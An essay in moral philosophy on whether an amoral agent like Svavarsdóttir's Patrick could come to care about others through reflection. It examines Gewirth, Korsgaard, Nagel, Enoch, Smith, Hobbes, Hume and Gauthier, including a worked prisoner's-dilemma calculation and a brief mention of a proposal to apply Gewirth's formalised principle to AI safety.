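# Whether an Amoral Agent Can Become Good Through Reflection

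## The amoral agent and what becoming good would mean

An amoral agent is one that moral considerations do not motivate, whether or not it understands them. Philosophers since Plato have asked whether such an agent could come to care about other people through reflection. The answer bears on whether morality has authority over everyone who reasons well or only over those who already have certain motives.

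The philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir gives a useful example in a 1999 paper on moral motivation. Virginia, who is willing to risk her social position to help victims of political persecution, tries to get Patrick to help them too. Patrick agrees that helping would be right but says he doesn't care. In a commentary on the paper, Wallace (2001) writes that Patrick seems skilled at moral judgment but has no tendency to act on it. Another commentary, by Johnson (2001), notes that Patrick is also honest and strong-willed. Svavarsdóttir does not want readers to attribute his answer to pretence, weakness of will or a poor grasp of moral words.

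Some philosophers think nobody could be like Patrick, because sincerely judging an act right always brings some motivation to do it. On their view, he must either feel a slight pull towards helping or not mean what he says. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, calls the possibility of such people a matter of considerable debate, and research on psychopathy is relevant to it. For now it is simplest to take Patrick at his word and ask what he wants instead.

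### Four men who could give Patrick's answer

A final aim is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental aim is something it wants as a means to something else. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), Philippa Foot gives the example of a man who should warm the jug because he wants his coffee hot, though he has no interest in warm jugs themselves. Wanting, in this sense, need not involve any feeling. Foot says that someone who wants to be a respectable philosopher should get up in the morning and work, even on a morning when he feels nothing at the thought of being one.

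Svavarsdóttir says that Patrick does not care about doing right. That leaves open what his final aims are, and at least four men with different aims could give Virginia the same reply.

One Patrick is neutral, with no final aim for or against the welfare of others. Suppose he wants to catalogue every moss in the county and has no aims concerning the persecuted strangers. He could still do them great harm if they were in the way of his work. Another Patrick is selfish and wants his own comfort, money and standing. A third loves his sister and two old friends, wants their good for its own sake, and gives strangers no weight. The last has a cruel or alien final aim. He might want the strangers to suffer or the world's cities to stand empty, and his aims are consistent with each other. Philosophers sometimes call a fully informed agent of this sort a coherent eccentric.

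All four want something. In *The amoralist*, Bernard Williams (1993) distinguishes them from a man who asks "Why should I do anything?" out of despair. Williams doubts that anyone could argue such a man into caring about something, and says he needs "help, or hope, not reasonings."

Virginia might warn Patrick that a government which locks up strangers this year may come for his property next year. The selfish man should listen, and so should the moss-cataloguer, who can't do his work from a cell. But each acquires only an instrumental aim, which lapses once the danger has passed. She might instead ask how he would feel if the police had taken his sister. This question has some force for the man who loves his sister, because he already has the right sort of concern and Virginia is only asking him to extend it to strangers, though he can reply that they are not his sister. It doesn't work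 on the selfish man, because he has no such concern to extend.

Or Virginia might describe what happens in the prisons. Johnson expects her to do this in more and more detail, even though she can see that Patrick has no desire to be moral. In Johnson's view, her persistence makes sense only if she believes that moral considerations can motivate on their own; otherwise, arguing with him would be pointless. A simpler explanation is that she does not know which Patrick she is talking to and hopes he has some pity that the details will stir. She loses nothing by trying with three of the four possible Patricks, though the cruel one would enjoy what he hears.

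So an argument can succeed with one amoral agent and fail, or backfire, with another. An argument that worked on all four would have to start from something that every agent who reasons at all already accepts, and much of the disagreement among philosophers is about whether any such starting point exists.

### Acting well, judging well and caring

"Becoming good" is ambiguous too. It can mean acting well, judging well, or caring about others for their own sake, and Patrick already judges well.

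Suppose Patrick starts sending money to the prisoners' families because Virginia has influential friends. He now acts better than he did, but as Foot says, a man who is honest only because it benefits him does not have the virtue of honesty, and the same goes for Patrick's generosity. Foot contrasts him with someone who wants only other people's good, not a reputation for charity or the pleasant role of helper. Both men may give the same amount, but Patrick will stop if Virginia's friends lose power. Even someone who cares about others can judge badly, as when a loving relative gives terrible advice.

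Someone might also act well out of duty, with no particular warmth towards anyone. Immanuel Kant thought that this respect for the moral law distinguished truly moral action. Others find it a little cold. Wallace recounts a disagreement between Svavarsdóttir and the philosopher Michael Smith, who argued that good people are typically moved directly by honesty, fairness and the welfare of others. Smith thought that a person moved only by the wish to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, has made a fetish of morality. Svavarsdóttir saw nothing wrong with the wish, and thought that a person who begins with it may in time come to care about honesty and other people's welfare in their own right. If so, Patrick could end up caring if he decided to behave well on principle, though he would first need some motive for adopting the principle.

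Caring about others for their own sake is the hardest part of becoming good to achieve through reflection. A clever selfish man can reason his way to good behaviour as long as it benefits him, and Patrick's case shows that a man can reason his way to correct moral judgments without otherwise changing.

### Having a reason, being irrational and actually changing

When Virginia tells Patrick that he should start caring, she might mean that he has a reason to, or that he would be irrational not to. Or she might be predicting that he would start caring if he thought about it properly. People often move between these claims without noticing, even though one can be true when another is false.

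Wallace reserves the word "irrational" for people who fail to act or think in line with their own judgments about what they have reason to do. If a man in mid-career has good reason to save for retirement but does not accept that he does, his failure to save is imprudent but need not be irrational. The same distinction separates two versions of Patrick. The first agrees that his obligation to the strangers counts strongly in favour of helping them but feels no inclination to help, perhaps because he is depressed. He is irrational by his own judgment. The second agrees that he has the obligation but denies that it gives him any reason to act. Wallace thinks the second sounds more like Svavarsdóttir's Patrick. He also thinks that moral considerations do give people reasons, so in his view the second Patrick is mistaken about his reasons but not irrational.

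Foot grants the amoral man more. She holds that to act irrationally is to defeat one's own purposes in some way, and immorality need not do that. In her phrase, we can convict the man who rejects morality of villainy but not of inconsistency. She also denies that moral considerations automatically give him a reason to act, and compares morality with etiquette. The rule that one answers a third-person invitation in the third person applies even to a guest who thinks it nonsense, but he may rightly deny that he has any reason to follow it. Foot later abandoned this position. In a passage reproduced in a discussion thread titled *Furthering Philippa Foot*, she explains that she had assumed reasons had to rest on an agent's desires.

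That assumption is central, and some philosophers still hold it. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from what he already cares about could motivate him to do it. Philosophers call this an internal reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) gives the example of a bank robber who cares about nothing he would gain by leaving banks alone. The moral demand not to rob still applies to him, but on Williams's view he has no reason to comply.

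Skorupski (2001), a third commentator on Svavarsdóttir, argues from blame that Patrick has reason to help. Patrick accepts that he has a duty to help, and anyone who fails in a duty is blameworthy. But nobody can reasonably blame a person for doing what he had most reason to do. So if we can reasonably blame Patrick for not helping, he must have had most reason to help. The argument is valid, but it depends on the link between blame and reasons. Williams accepted something close to that link, since he thought that to blame a man is to treat him as someone who had a reason to do the right thing. But he concluded that blame of that kind is out of place when the person had no such reason. Skorupski's argument therefore won't convince anyone who was not already sure that Patrick is blameworthy in the full sense.

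Even if it did convince Patrick, he might not act on it. Skorupski allows him to grant that helping may well be what he has most reason to do and still ask, "but what is that to me?" Skorupski doubts that this question has an answer. People often fail to act on their own conclusions in small ways. For example, a driver low on petrol thinks he should stop at the next station and then drives past it.

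The prediction can also come true while the other two claims are false. Patrick might fall in love, or lose someone close to him, and find afterwards that strangers' troubles upset him. He would have changed without anyone showing him a reason. This would not show that an amoral agent can become good through reflection, because the reflection itself has to help cause the change.

### Reflection on one's own motives

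Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gave the standard account of taking a view of one's own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, while a second-order desire is a desire about which desires to have or to act on. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, but has no wish to take the drug. More commonly, someone wants a particular desire to determine what he does, as when a man wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

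A wanton is an agent that has desires but no second-order volitions, meaning that it does not care which of its desires moves it to act. Frankfurt counts all non-human animals that have desires as wantons, along with very young children and perhaps some adults. A wanton may deliberate at length and very well about how to get what it wants, but it never asks whether its desires are worth having.

Three addicts can have the same irresistible craving but different attitudes toward it. The unwilling addict hates the craving and fights it, but loses. The wanton addict may have mixed desires too, but he doesn't care which prevails. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would take steps to renew the craving if it began to fade. Reflective endorsement means examining a motive and approving of it, and a willing addict who had thought about his craving would be a clear case.

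Patrick could resemble any of the three. He may never have considered his indifference to strangers, he may have considered it and found that it suits him, or he may wish he were different. Someone can therefore stop being a wanton without becoming good. The cruel Patrick, for example, can reflect on his cruelty and endorse it. Frankfurt acknowledges in a footnote that second-order volitions need not express a moral stance, that people can form them capriciously, and that there is no essential restriction on their basis.

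The Patrick who wishes he were different is in an odd position, because on Frankfurt's account a person can want a desire to be the one that moves him only if he already has that desire. A man with no concern for strangers could want to have some, as the physician wants the craving, but he could not strictly want it to govern him. This seems too strong, and Frankfurt concedes a possible exception. Someone might admire another person so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves her, without knowing what that is. If Patrick came to admire Virginia in this way, that would give him a starting point for change that his present concerns do not.

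How far reflection can take him also depends on what he reflects about. If he thinks only about means, as even the rational wanton does, he gets better at what he was already doing. He can also check his aims for consistency. If he values his honesty but makes his money from a regime that requires him to lie, he has to give something up once he notices the conflict. But consistency doesn't determine which aim he should drop, so a cruel man with one remaining kind impulse can make his aims consistent by getting rid of that impulse.

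Patrick can instead ask whether his final aims are worth having, such as whether his own comfort is worth wanting for its own sake, and worth more than other people's. But it is hard to say what standard he should use. Judging these aims by his other aims would just be checking for consistency again. If he uses a standard that doesn't depend on what he wants, someone has to explain what it is and why an amoral agent like Patrick would be moved by it.

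### Whether moral facts would settle the matter

Appealing to moral facts for that standard does not settle whether Patrick would come to care about morality. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, and anti-realism denies this. J. L. Mackie, a critic of objective values, read Plato as holding that anyone who knew the good would pursue it and overrule any contrary inclination. Mackie argued that nothing in the world has such a power. Realists need not believe in it either, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) points out, because a person's psychological make-up can keep him from being moved by a moral fact he grasps. David Brink takes this line in his 1989 defence of realism, which, according to a review by Silverstein, combines objective moral facts with the denial of any conceptual connection between moral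 claims and motivation. On this view, Patrick could know all the moral facts for the rest of his life and still not care. Anti-realism does not settle the question either. If there are no moral facts, Patrick cannot discover them, but he might still discover that he cares about suffering more than he had supposed, or come to care about it.

### The main answers

Theorists disagree about what would become of Patrick if he kept thinking. Moral rationalists say that reason requires concern for others, so his indifference rests on a mistake he could discover. Others expect concern to grow, if at all, from motives he already has, such as self-interest or love for his sister. Some psychologists and philosophers describe moral reasoning as developing in stages and taking more people into account as it advances. Another view is that he could adopt new values, by endorsing them or by practising them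 until they became his own. Opponents of all these views hold that reflection improves his choice of means but leaves his final aims unchanged. Others change the question by identifying the good with what an idealised version of Patrick, or of humanity, would want.

These answers disagree on three questions. The first is whether understanding morality makes an agent care about it. Rationalists and stage theorists have the most need to show that it does. The second is whether reflection changes conduct, since a man may revise his opinions and behave as before. The third is whether agents who start with different values would reach similar ones after reflection. Anyone who defines the good by what an idealised agent would want has to address this question, because an idealised Patrick and an idealised Virginia might still want different things.

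## The view that reason alone requires concern for others

If moral rationalists are right, Patrick could find his mistake without gaining a new desire or learning new facts about the prisoners, and one argument should work on all four versions of him. Alan Gewirth, Christine Korsgaard and Thomas Nagel each tried to provide such an argument. The neutral agent, here the moss-cataloguer, is the best test of these arguments because he has no kindness or cruelty to affect his response.

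### Gewirth's argument from agency

Gewirth published his argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978). As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains, he does not try to derive rights directly from facts about people. He tries to show what every agent has to claim from his own point of view, simply because he does things for purposes. Patrick would reason like this:

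1. I act for a purpose I have chosen, so I regard it as worth achieving.
2. I can't achieve this or any other purpose without freedom and well-being, so I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
3. Other people therefore ought not to interfere with them, which means that I have a right to them.
4. My ground for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
5. Every other agent therefore has the same right.

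An agent judges whether a purpose is "worth achieving" by whatever standards he has, so a burglar thinks his burglary worth achieving. Freedom is control of one's behaviour through one's own unforced and informed choice. Well-being includes life, health, food and shelter, and whatever else an agent needs to keep or extend his abilities, so theft and broken promises damage it and education adds to it.

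Gewirth called his conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires each agent to respect the freedom and well-being of the people his actions affect, as well as his own. It also requires him to help people who can't secure these goods for themselves, if he would lose nothing comparable. For example, a man should save a drowning child even if it ruins his clothes. Since prisoners have lost more than Patrick would lose by risking his social position, he should presumably do what Virginia asks. If he refuses, then in Gewirth's view he contradicts himself, because he denies others something he must claim for himself, even though his reason for claiming it also applies to them.

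Accepting the principle would not make Patrick fond of anyone. He might respect the strangers' rights just to be consistent. Still, if he lived by the principle, he would behave very differently from the Patrick who doesn't care.

### Where the neutral agent can refuse

The moss-cataloguer wants to finish his catalogue, so he can accept the first step. He can also accept that he needs liberty, health and accurate information, whatever he does next. He doesn't have to value his life for its own sake. Deryck Beyleveld (2013), in *Williams’ False Dilemma*, writes that an agent ought to defend the conditions of his agency unless he is willing to suffer damage to his ability to act.

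The amoral agent can refuse to claim a right to his freedom. So far he has learned only that he ought to protect it because he needs it for his catalogue. If he had a right to it, other people would owe him a duty not to interfere. But he can want them to leave him alone, and can lock his door and threaten trespassers, without thinking it would be wrong of them to interfere.

If he did claim a right because he is an agent, he would find it hard to deny the same right to others. Suppose he says that he has it because he is the county's only moss expert. Gewirth would answer that the agent would have to claim the right even if he knew nothing about moss, since he would still have purposes and need freedom to pursue them. The right therefore can't depend on his expertise. Even Bernard Williams, who rejected Gewirth's conclusion, accepted that if agency is enough to give one person the right,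 it is enough for everyone.

The cataloguer might use "right" in a weaker sense, to mean a demand he has good reason to make. He could then admit that everyone else has equally good reason to make the same demand. Similarly, two collectors bidding for a rare specimen can each see that the other is sensible to bid, but neither has any reason to let the other win.

### Williams's objection and Beyleveld's reply

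Williams made a similar objection in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He accepted that an agent can reasonably prescribe that others not interfere with his freedom. If a second agent issues the same prescription, both are reasonable, but neither yet has a reason to obey the other, because one person's reasons "are not in themselves reasons for another's doing anything".

He also doubted that wanting something so much could create a right to it. An agent wants his particular projects to succeed at least as much as he wants his freedom, but it would be absurd for him to claim a right to their success. An agent also doesn't have to make rules for other people. If the agent had to choose between a rule allowing interference and a rule against it, he would choose the second, but he can decline to make either and still want people to leave him alone.

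Beyleveld replies that Williams attacks the wrong argument. On Beyleveld's reading, Gewirth starts from what an agent must accept to understand what being an agent is, not from what the agent wants. The agent must accept, among other things, that he ought to take the necessary means to his ends or give up the ends. While he is pursuing a project, he necessarily wants it to succeed, but he may not want the general conditions of agency, even though he ought to. Beyleveld therefore thinks the argument gives the cataloguer a right to freedom but not to a finished catalogue.

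Beyleveld also denies that an agent can decline to make a rule. The agent might think that others must interfere with him against his will, that they have a right to, that they have a duty not to, or that no rule applies. If he thinks no rule applies, his view leaves him free not to oppose interference, but as an agent he has to oppose it. Beyleveld concludes that the agent must think others have a duty not to interfere.

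The cataloguer can have a reason to resist interference without thinking that others have a duty not to interfere, because his reason can come entirely from his own purposes. Similarly, a goalkeeper has to oppose every shot at her goal, and she would misunderstand her position if she didn't. But her reason comes from her own role, and she doesn't think that strikers have a duty not to shoot.

In *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?*, Beyleveld also argues that Patrick's attitude to his own need for freedom must already amount to claiming a right, because if he treated Virginia's need exactly as he must treat his own, he would have to grant her a right to freedom. But Patrick has accepted only that he himself ought to protect his freedom. If he extends that attitude to Virginia, he must accept that he ought to protect hers too, which does give her a claim on him. The matching claim in his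 own case is only a claim on himself, and it puts Virginia under no duty.

Gewirth's argument must still get from "my reason" to "a reason for everyone". Beyleveld acknowledges that this takes more than each agent having to accept certain commitments about himself. Each must also treat the corresponding commitments of every other agent as binding on him. In support, Beyleveld argues that Patrick can't understand himself as the particular agent he is without understanding that he is an agent. Patrick's reason for defending his freedom is that he is an agent, and Virginia has the same reason for defending hers. If being an agent gives Patrick authority over what happens to him, it gives Virginia the same authority over what happens to her, and he can't consistently override it.

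The argument is ingenious, but Patrick has admitted only that he ought to look after himself, not that he has authority over anyone else's conduct. The two collectors also have the same kind of reason for bidding, but that doesn't make either of them support the other's bid. Beyleveld argues that even if this part of the argument fails, anyone who already believes in equal concern and respect for all agents must accept Gewirth's principle. That may persuade Virginia, but Patrick doesn't believe in equal concern.

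### The computer-checked proof

In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof for the Principle of Generic Consistency* (2026, first released in 2018), Fuenmayor and Benzmüller translated the argument into Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated axioms). They combined a formal logic of obligation with David Kaplan's logic for words such as "I", because Gewirth's argument proceeds from each agent's own point of view. In Kaplan's logic, a sentence such as "I am here now" can be valid because it is true whenever anyone says it.

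Fuenmayor and Benzmüller proved two versions of the principle. In the weak version, every agent can truly say "I have a claim right to my freedom and well-being." In the strong version, every agent can truly say that all agents have this right. Both proofs rest on these premises:

- Anyone who acts on a purpose regards it as good, and regards as good whatever he needs for it.
- Every purpose requires freedom and well-being, which each agent could have and could also lack.
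- Agency is essential to anyone who has it, so an agent counts as an agent from everyone's point of view.
- If something is possible, then it ought to be the case on condition that it is necessarily good for some agent.
- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible.
- Someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when circumstances rule it out.

They define a right in terms of obligation, so an agent has a right to something if it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with his having it.

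The proofs are correct. A second program searched for a situation in which all the axioms hold and found one with a single individual and two possible worlds, so the axioms are consistent. Anyone who accepts them has to accept the conclusion, but neither program can determine whether an amoral agent has to accept the axioms.

The cataloguer would object to the premise that turns what is good for an agent into what ought to be the case. He accepts that he ought to secure his freedom for the sake of his own purposes. The premise leads to the much stronger claim that it ought to be the case that he is free, with no mention of whose purposes this serves. Once he grants that, he is close to granting that nobody ought to interfere with him. The argument therefore still relies on the disputed step from need to right, but now largely assumes it in an axiom. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they added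 this premise to make the argument valid, and they describe it as the weakest they could find.

The premise about interference is also odd, because it implies that if a rockfall traps the cataloguer in a quarry, someone has interfered with him. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) wrote *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* to show that a computer can handle a complicated ethical theory, and they say that they are not trying to defend Gewirth. While doing this, they found and repaired some minor problems in his argument.

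Others hope to use the result to make AI safe. *Safety without alignment* (2023) includes the formalisation in a research plan for artificial general intelligence, on the grounds that if Gewirth's argument is sound, his principle binds any such system as well as any human. A system that started from these axioms would reach the principle, but one with the moss-cataloguer's outlook could reject the added premise, and the proof would then give it no reason to respect anyone.

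### Korsgaard's argument from practical identity

Korsgaard begins with reflection instead of the needs of agents. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she says that other animals simply act on their desires, whereas a person can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives him a reason to act. She then argues roughly as follows:

1. When I reflect on a desire, I can't act on it until I decide that it gives me a reason.
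2. I decide this by appealing to a practical identity, which is a description under which I value myself, such as a scientist, a brother or a citizen.
3. I could give up any one of these identities, but if I gave up all of them I would have no reasons and could not act.
4. I need some identity or other because I am human, in the sense of being a reflective creature that needs reasons. So if I treat any of my identities as a source of reasons, I must value my humanity.
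5. Reasons are not private, so I must value other people's humanity as well.

Philosophy News reproduces the passage in which she concludes that "you must value your own humanity if you are to act at all".

Korsgaard does not claim that the need for reasons alone produces morality. She agrees with Kant that a free will must act on a law of its own. But a person could make it their law to follow the desire of the moment, as a wanton would, or to serve their own interests over their whole life. Only the last two steps could rule out these laws.

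The moss-cataloguer has a practical identity, since he values himself as a botanist. He can agree that he couldn't be one without the ability to reflect and still deny that he has to value that ability for its own sake. Medicine likewise would have no value without illness, but doctors don't have to value illness. Korsgaard would say that humanity is more than a background condition, because people give their ends value by choosing them. She later writes in *Valuing Our Humanity* that we take what is good for us to be good absolutely, and so express the value we necessarily place on ourselves. But the cataloguer need not think that his catalogue is good absolutely. He thinks it is worth his time and doesn't expect anyone else to care about moss. Sharon Street agrees with Korsgaard that value depends on the people who value things, but she denies that valuing as such commits anyone to morality.

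Even if he valued his own humanity, he would still need a reason to value Virginia's. Korsgaard answers that reasons are public in the way the meanings of words are. Someone who knows a language can't hear it as mere noise, and if a person he is hurting shouts at him to stop, he hears a reason to stop. This describes most people's reactions well, but someone can understand a reason without sharing it, as a customs officer does when he understands why a smuggler wants to avoid a search.

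G. A. Cohen raised a related problem about a Mafioso who identifies with a code of loyalty and violence. On Korsgaard's account, the code seems to give him real obligations. She accepted that in a sense it does, but thought he would find a deeper obligation to give up his way of life if he reflected far enough. If he can stop before the last two steps without making a mistake, he will not find that obligation.

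### Nagel's argument from impersonal reasons

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel compares concern for other people with concern for one's own future. A man who knows that he will have toothache next month has a reason to see a dentist now, even if he has no present desire to go, because next month is as real as today. Other people are also as real as he is. Applied to pain, the argument is this:

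1. I am in pain, and I judge that there is a reason to stop it.
2. I am one person among others who are equally real, so I can describe the situation from the outside, without mentioning which person is me.
3. If my judgment was sound, I can still make it from the outside: there is a reason to stop that person's pain.
4. The outside description doesn't mention that the person is me, so the reason can't depend on that.
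5. Anyone's pain therefore gives everyone, including me, a reason to stop it.

Nagel thought that a person who refused to reason in this way could not fully regard himself as one person among others. He also appealed to resentment. If a stranger were standing on your sore foot and refused to move, you would resent it as well as dislike it, because you would think your pain gave him a reason to get off.

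The moss-cataloguer can answer without treating himself as special. Looking at everyone from the outside, he can judge that each person, himself included, has a reason to stop his or her own pain. This judgment still gives him no reason to stop Virginia's pain. He also need not feel resentment when someone stands on his foot, since he may only want the other person's foot to move.

Nagel later gave up the claim that every reason is a reason for everyone. He still defended it for pain in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), where he relied more on what pain is like. When someone is in agony, the awfulness of the agony seems to call for relief, and whose agony it is hardly seems to matter. Many people find this convincing, and it may well be true, but it would not show that the cataloguer contradicts himself. In Wallace's terms, he would be mistaken about his reasons without being irrational. He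 would have to notice something about pain that he had missed, and going over the logic again might not help.

### Why be an agent?

Even if one of these arguments succeeded, Patrick might not care. Korsgaard is a constitutivist, meaning that she traces the authority of norms to the features that make something an agent (Leffler, *The Constitution of Constitutivism*, 2019). In 2006 David Enoch objected that a person could be indifferent to having those features. He imagined a "shmagent", who lacks whatever commits agents to these norms but otherwise resembles an agent as closely as possible. If someone tells Patrick that he can't be an agent without respecting strangers, he can reply that he is content to be a shmagent.

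Philosophers often explain the objection with chess. If a man moves his rook diagonally, he isn't playing chess, but pointing this out gives him no reason to stop unless he has a reason to play chess. Enoch argued that the rules of agency likewise have authority over Patrick only if he has a reason to be an agent. The nature of agency can't supply that reason, so it can't be the source of all norms.

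A common reply is that people can give up chess but can't give up agency. Anyone who asks whether he has a reason to be an agent is already deliberating about what to do, and so is already acting as an agent. According to *The Shmagency Question* (2015), some constitutivists think the norms of agency have authority because nobody can escape agency. But inescapability isn't enough on its own, since a conscript who can't leave the army may still have no reason to be a good soldier.

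A better reply is that Patrick may not need a reason to be an agent. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if they have no reason to be agents. This seems right, since mortals have reason to make wills even though nobody has a reason to be mortal. Beyleveld answers Enoch differently, saying that a man who rejects Gewirth's principle is still an agent but has failed to understand what he is. If the man asks why he should care about understanding himself, Beyleveld thinks, he assumes that reasons depend on desires. He also incoherently attributes motives to himself while implying that he is not an agent.

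These replies are convincing for undemanding norms, such as the requirement to take means to one's ends. Someone who never did so could hardly count as having ends, so perhaps no agent can opt out of that requirement, and Patrick doesn't want to. But he can plan and deliberate without respecting strangers. If respect for others is part of only some better or fuller kind of agency, Patrick lacks that kind, and Enoch can ask again why he should want it. Leffler finds that new forms of the objection apply to the leading constitutivists' views. His own version of constitutivism starts from desires and instrumental rationality, and concludes that everyone has reasons to cooperate with other cooperative agents.

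### Smith's ideal agent

Michael Smith has recently tried to show that a fuller kind of rationality includes concern for others. Thirty years earlier, in *The Moral Problem*, he had argued that fully rational people would come to want the same things. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024) calls that attempt a failure. Smith imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who examine each other's premises and make their own beliefs as coherent as they can. One ends up a utilitarian, who wants the best overall results, and the other a contractualist, who looks for principles that people could justify to one another. To say which of them had started from credible premises, Smith would have had to assume the moral truths he was trying to establish.

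Smith's new argument starts without moral assumptions. Some kinds come with a standard for being a good example of them. A good parasite, for instance, succeeds in living off its host. Smith thinks "agent" is a kind like this. The best agents reliably do what they have most reason to do, and their success doesn't depend on luck. Weakness of will can prevent this, so an ideal agent needs self-control. An agent's later desires can also conflict with his earlier ones, and other people can get in his way.

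Smith proposes that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, all of whom want everyone to have the abilities that agency requires and want not to interfere with anyone. If so, every agent has a reason to help others and leave them free, whatever he happens to want. If reasons instead depended only on an agent's own desires, once he had made them coherent and informed, an ideal agent would be safe from other people only if their desires happened to fit with his, he could dominate them, or he never met them. Smith thinks this would make the agent's success too fragile. He postpones the argument that his proposal is the best account of an ideal agent.

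The moss-cataloguer can agree that he would be safer in such a world. But other people's desire not to interfere protects his work, while his own desire not to interfere protects them. A good parasite doesn't need to want other parasites to do well, so Smith has to explain why a good agent needs to want other agents to do well. Smith faces much the same difficulty as Gewirth. It is easy to show that each agent has a reason to want everyone else to be considerate, but much harder to show that this gives him a reason to be considerate himself.

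Smith describes how a man who accepted the conclusion might come to act on it. He imagines someone who pinches himself whenever he does not want to do what he believes he has most reason to do, and the pain makes him want to do it. If Patrick came to believe that he had most reason to help the prisoners, he could use similar self-control to make himself help. He would then be acting on an argument he had understood, though he might still feel nothing for the prisoners.

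## Starting from self-interest or from sympathy for a few

A man who rejects every argument from reason alone may still have motives that can lead him towards decent behaviour. The selfish Patrick wants to be safe and comfortable, and another Patrick loves his sister. Some philosophers have tried to build morality on self-interest, and others on sympathy for a few people.

### The man who can get away with it

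The case against relying on self-interest goes back at least to Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon tells Socrates about a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible. The shepherd seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne, and Glaucon thinks anyone else with the ring would behave just as badly. He puts to Socrates the view that people agree to be just only because they can't wrong others safely and fear what others might do to them. He also describes an unjust man with a spotless reputation and a just man who is tortured because everyone thinks he is wicked. Socrates has to show that the just man has the better life.

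Thomas Hobbes made a similar argument in *Leviathan* (1651) in reply to a character he called the Foole, who asks why he should keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit him. Davis (2017), in *Cooperative Capital Contractarianism*, quotes Hobbes's reply that people who have united for their own protection would accept someone who breaks agreements only by mistake, and that he can't count on them to make that mistake. Hobbes also wanted a sovereign to punish people who break their word. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, therefore calls Hobbes's answer political rather than moral, because the Foole behaves better but reasons as he did before.

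David Hume's "sensible knave", from his second *Enquiry* (1751), is more moderate and so harder to answer. The knave agrees that honesty is usually the best policy and makes an exception only when he would gain a lot and do little damage to society. Hume admitted that he probably couldn't satisfy anyone who thought this reasoning needed an answer. He could only point out that honest people enjoy a peace of mind the knave lacks, and that knaves often get caught.

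### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

David Gauthier tried to give the Foole a better answer. He started from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by failing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do worse than if they had cooperated. Suppose the moss-cataloguer and a rival agree to exchange records by post. Copying the records takes a week, so each would most like to receive the other's and send nothing. If both send nothing, neither gets any records, although both would have preferred the exchange. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, people can face this problem whatever their goals, so a neutral agent can face it as well as a selfish one.

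In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) distinguishes two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does what will best satisfy his own preferences. A constrained maximiser is willing to hold back for the sake of a fair arrangement that benefits everyone in it, but only with people he expects to cooperate too. Gauthier uses a theory of bargaining to work out the fair terms, and people with different values can reach a bargain without changing what any of them values.

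Someone who keeps promises to protect his reputation isn't necessarily a constrained maximiser, because the Foole can do that too. The two differ when breaking a promise would have no later consequences for them. Suppose the rival's parcel has arrived, the two men will never deal with each other again, and nobody else will hear about it. The straightforward maximiser keeps the parcel and sends nothing, while the constrained maximiser still copies out his records.

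MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, divides the argument into two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition, because people who have it do better in their dealings with each other. Second, once someone has it, acting on it is rational.

The first step depends on whether other people can tell what sort of person he is. In an early version, Gauthier assumed they could see this clearly. After Derek Parfit pointed out the assumption, Gauthier described people as "translucent" instead, meaning that others can judge their dispositions fairly well but not with certainty.

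### When constraint pays

How well do they have to judge? Suppose two strangers meet in a prisoner's dilemma, with these payoffs for each of them:

- 1 for exploiting a partner who cooperates
- u'' if both cooperate
- u' if both defect, meaning that neither cooperates
- 0 for cooperating with a partner who defects

The payoffs run from best to worst, so u'' is greater than u'. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, p is the chance that they recognise each other and cooperate. When one of them meets a straightforward maximiser, q is the chance that he wrongly trusts the other, who exploits him. In all other cases both defect and get u'.

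With probability rp, a constrained maximiser meets another and they cooperate, which gains him u'' − u' compared with mutual defection. With probability (1 − r)q, he meets a straightforward maximiser and trusts him, which loses him u'. His expected payoff is therefore:

u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'

A straightforward maximiser never cooperates, so he does better than u' only when he finds a constrained maximiser to exploit. This has probability rq and gains him 1 − u'. His expected payoff is:

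u' + rq(1 − u')

The constrained maximiser does better if rp(u'' − u') is greater than rq(1 − u') + (1 − r)qu'. Dividing both sides by rq(u'' − u') gives the condition:

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/[r(u'' − u')]

Uzan-Milofsky describes the ratio p/q as a measure of translucency. The first term on the right compares what a person gains by exploiting someone with what he gains by cooperating. The second reflects the risk of meeting a straightforward maximiser and grows as constrained maximisers become rarer.

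Suppose u' is 1/3 and u'' is 2/3. The first term is then 2 and the second is (1 − r)/r. If half the population are constrained maximisers, the total is 3, so p must be more than three times q. For example, if p is 2/3 and q is 1/5, a constrained maximiser can expect 0.411 and a straightforward maximiser 0.400. If only one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, p must be more than eleven times q, but if nine in ten are, p need only be a little over twice q.

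The threshold also depends on the payoffs. In Davis's version of the original story, two prisoners get 4 years each if both stay silent and 16 each if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets 20. If every year counts as equally bad, u'' is 0.8 and u' is 0.2. Then p needs to be only about 1.7 times q in an evenly divided population, because cooperation secures most of what a prisoner could gain by betraying his partner.

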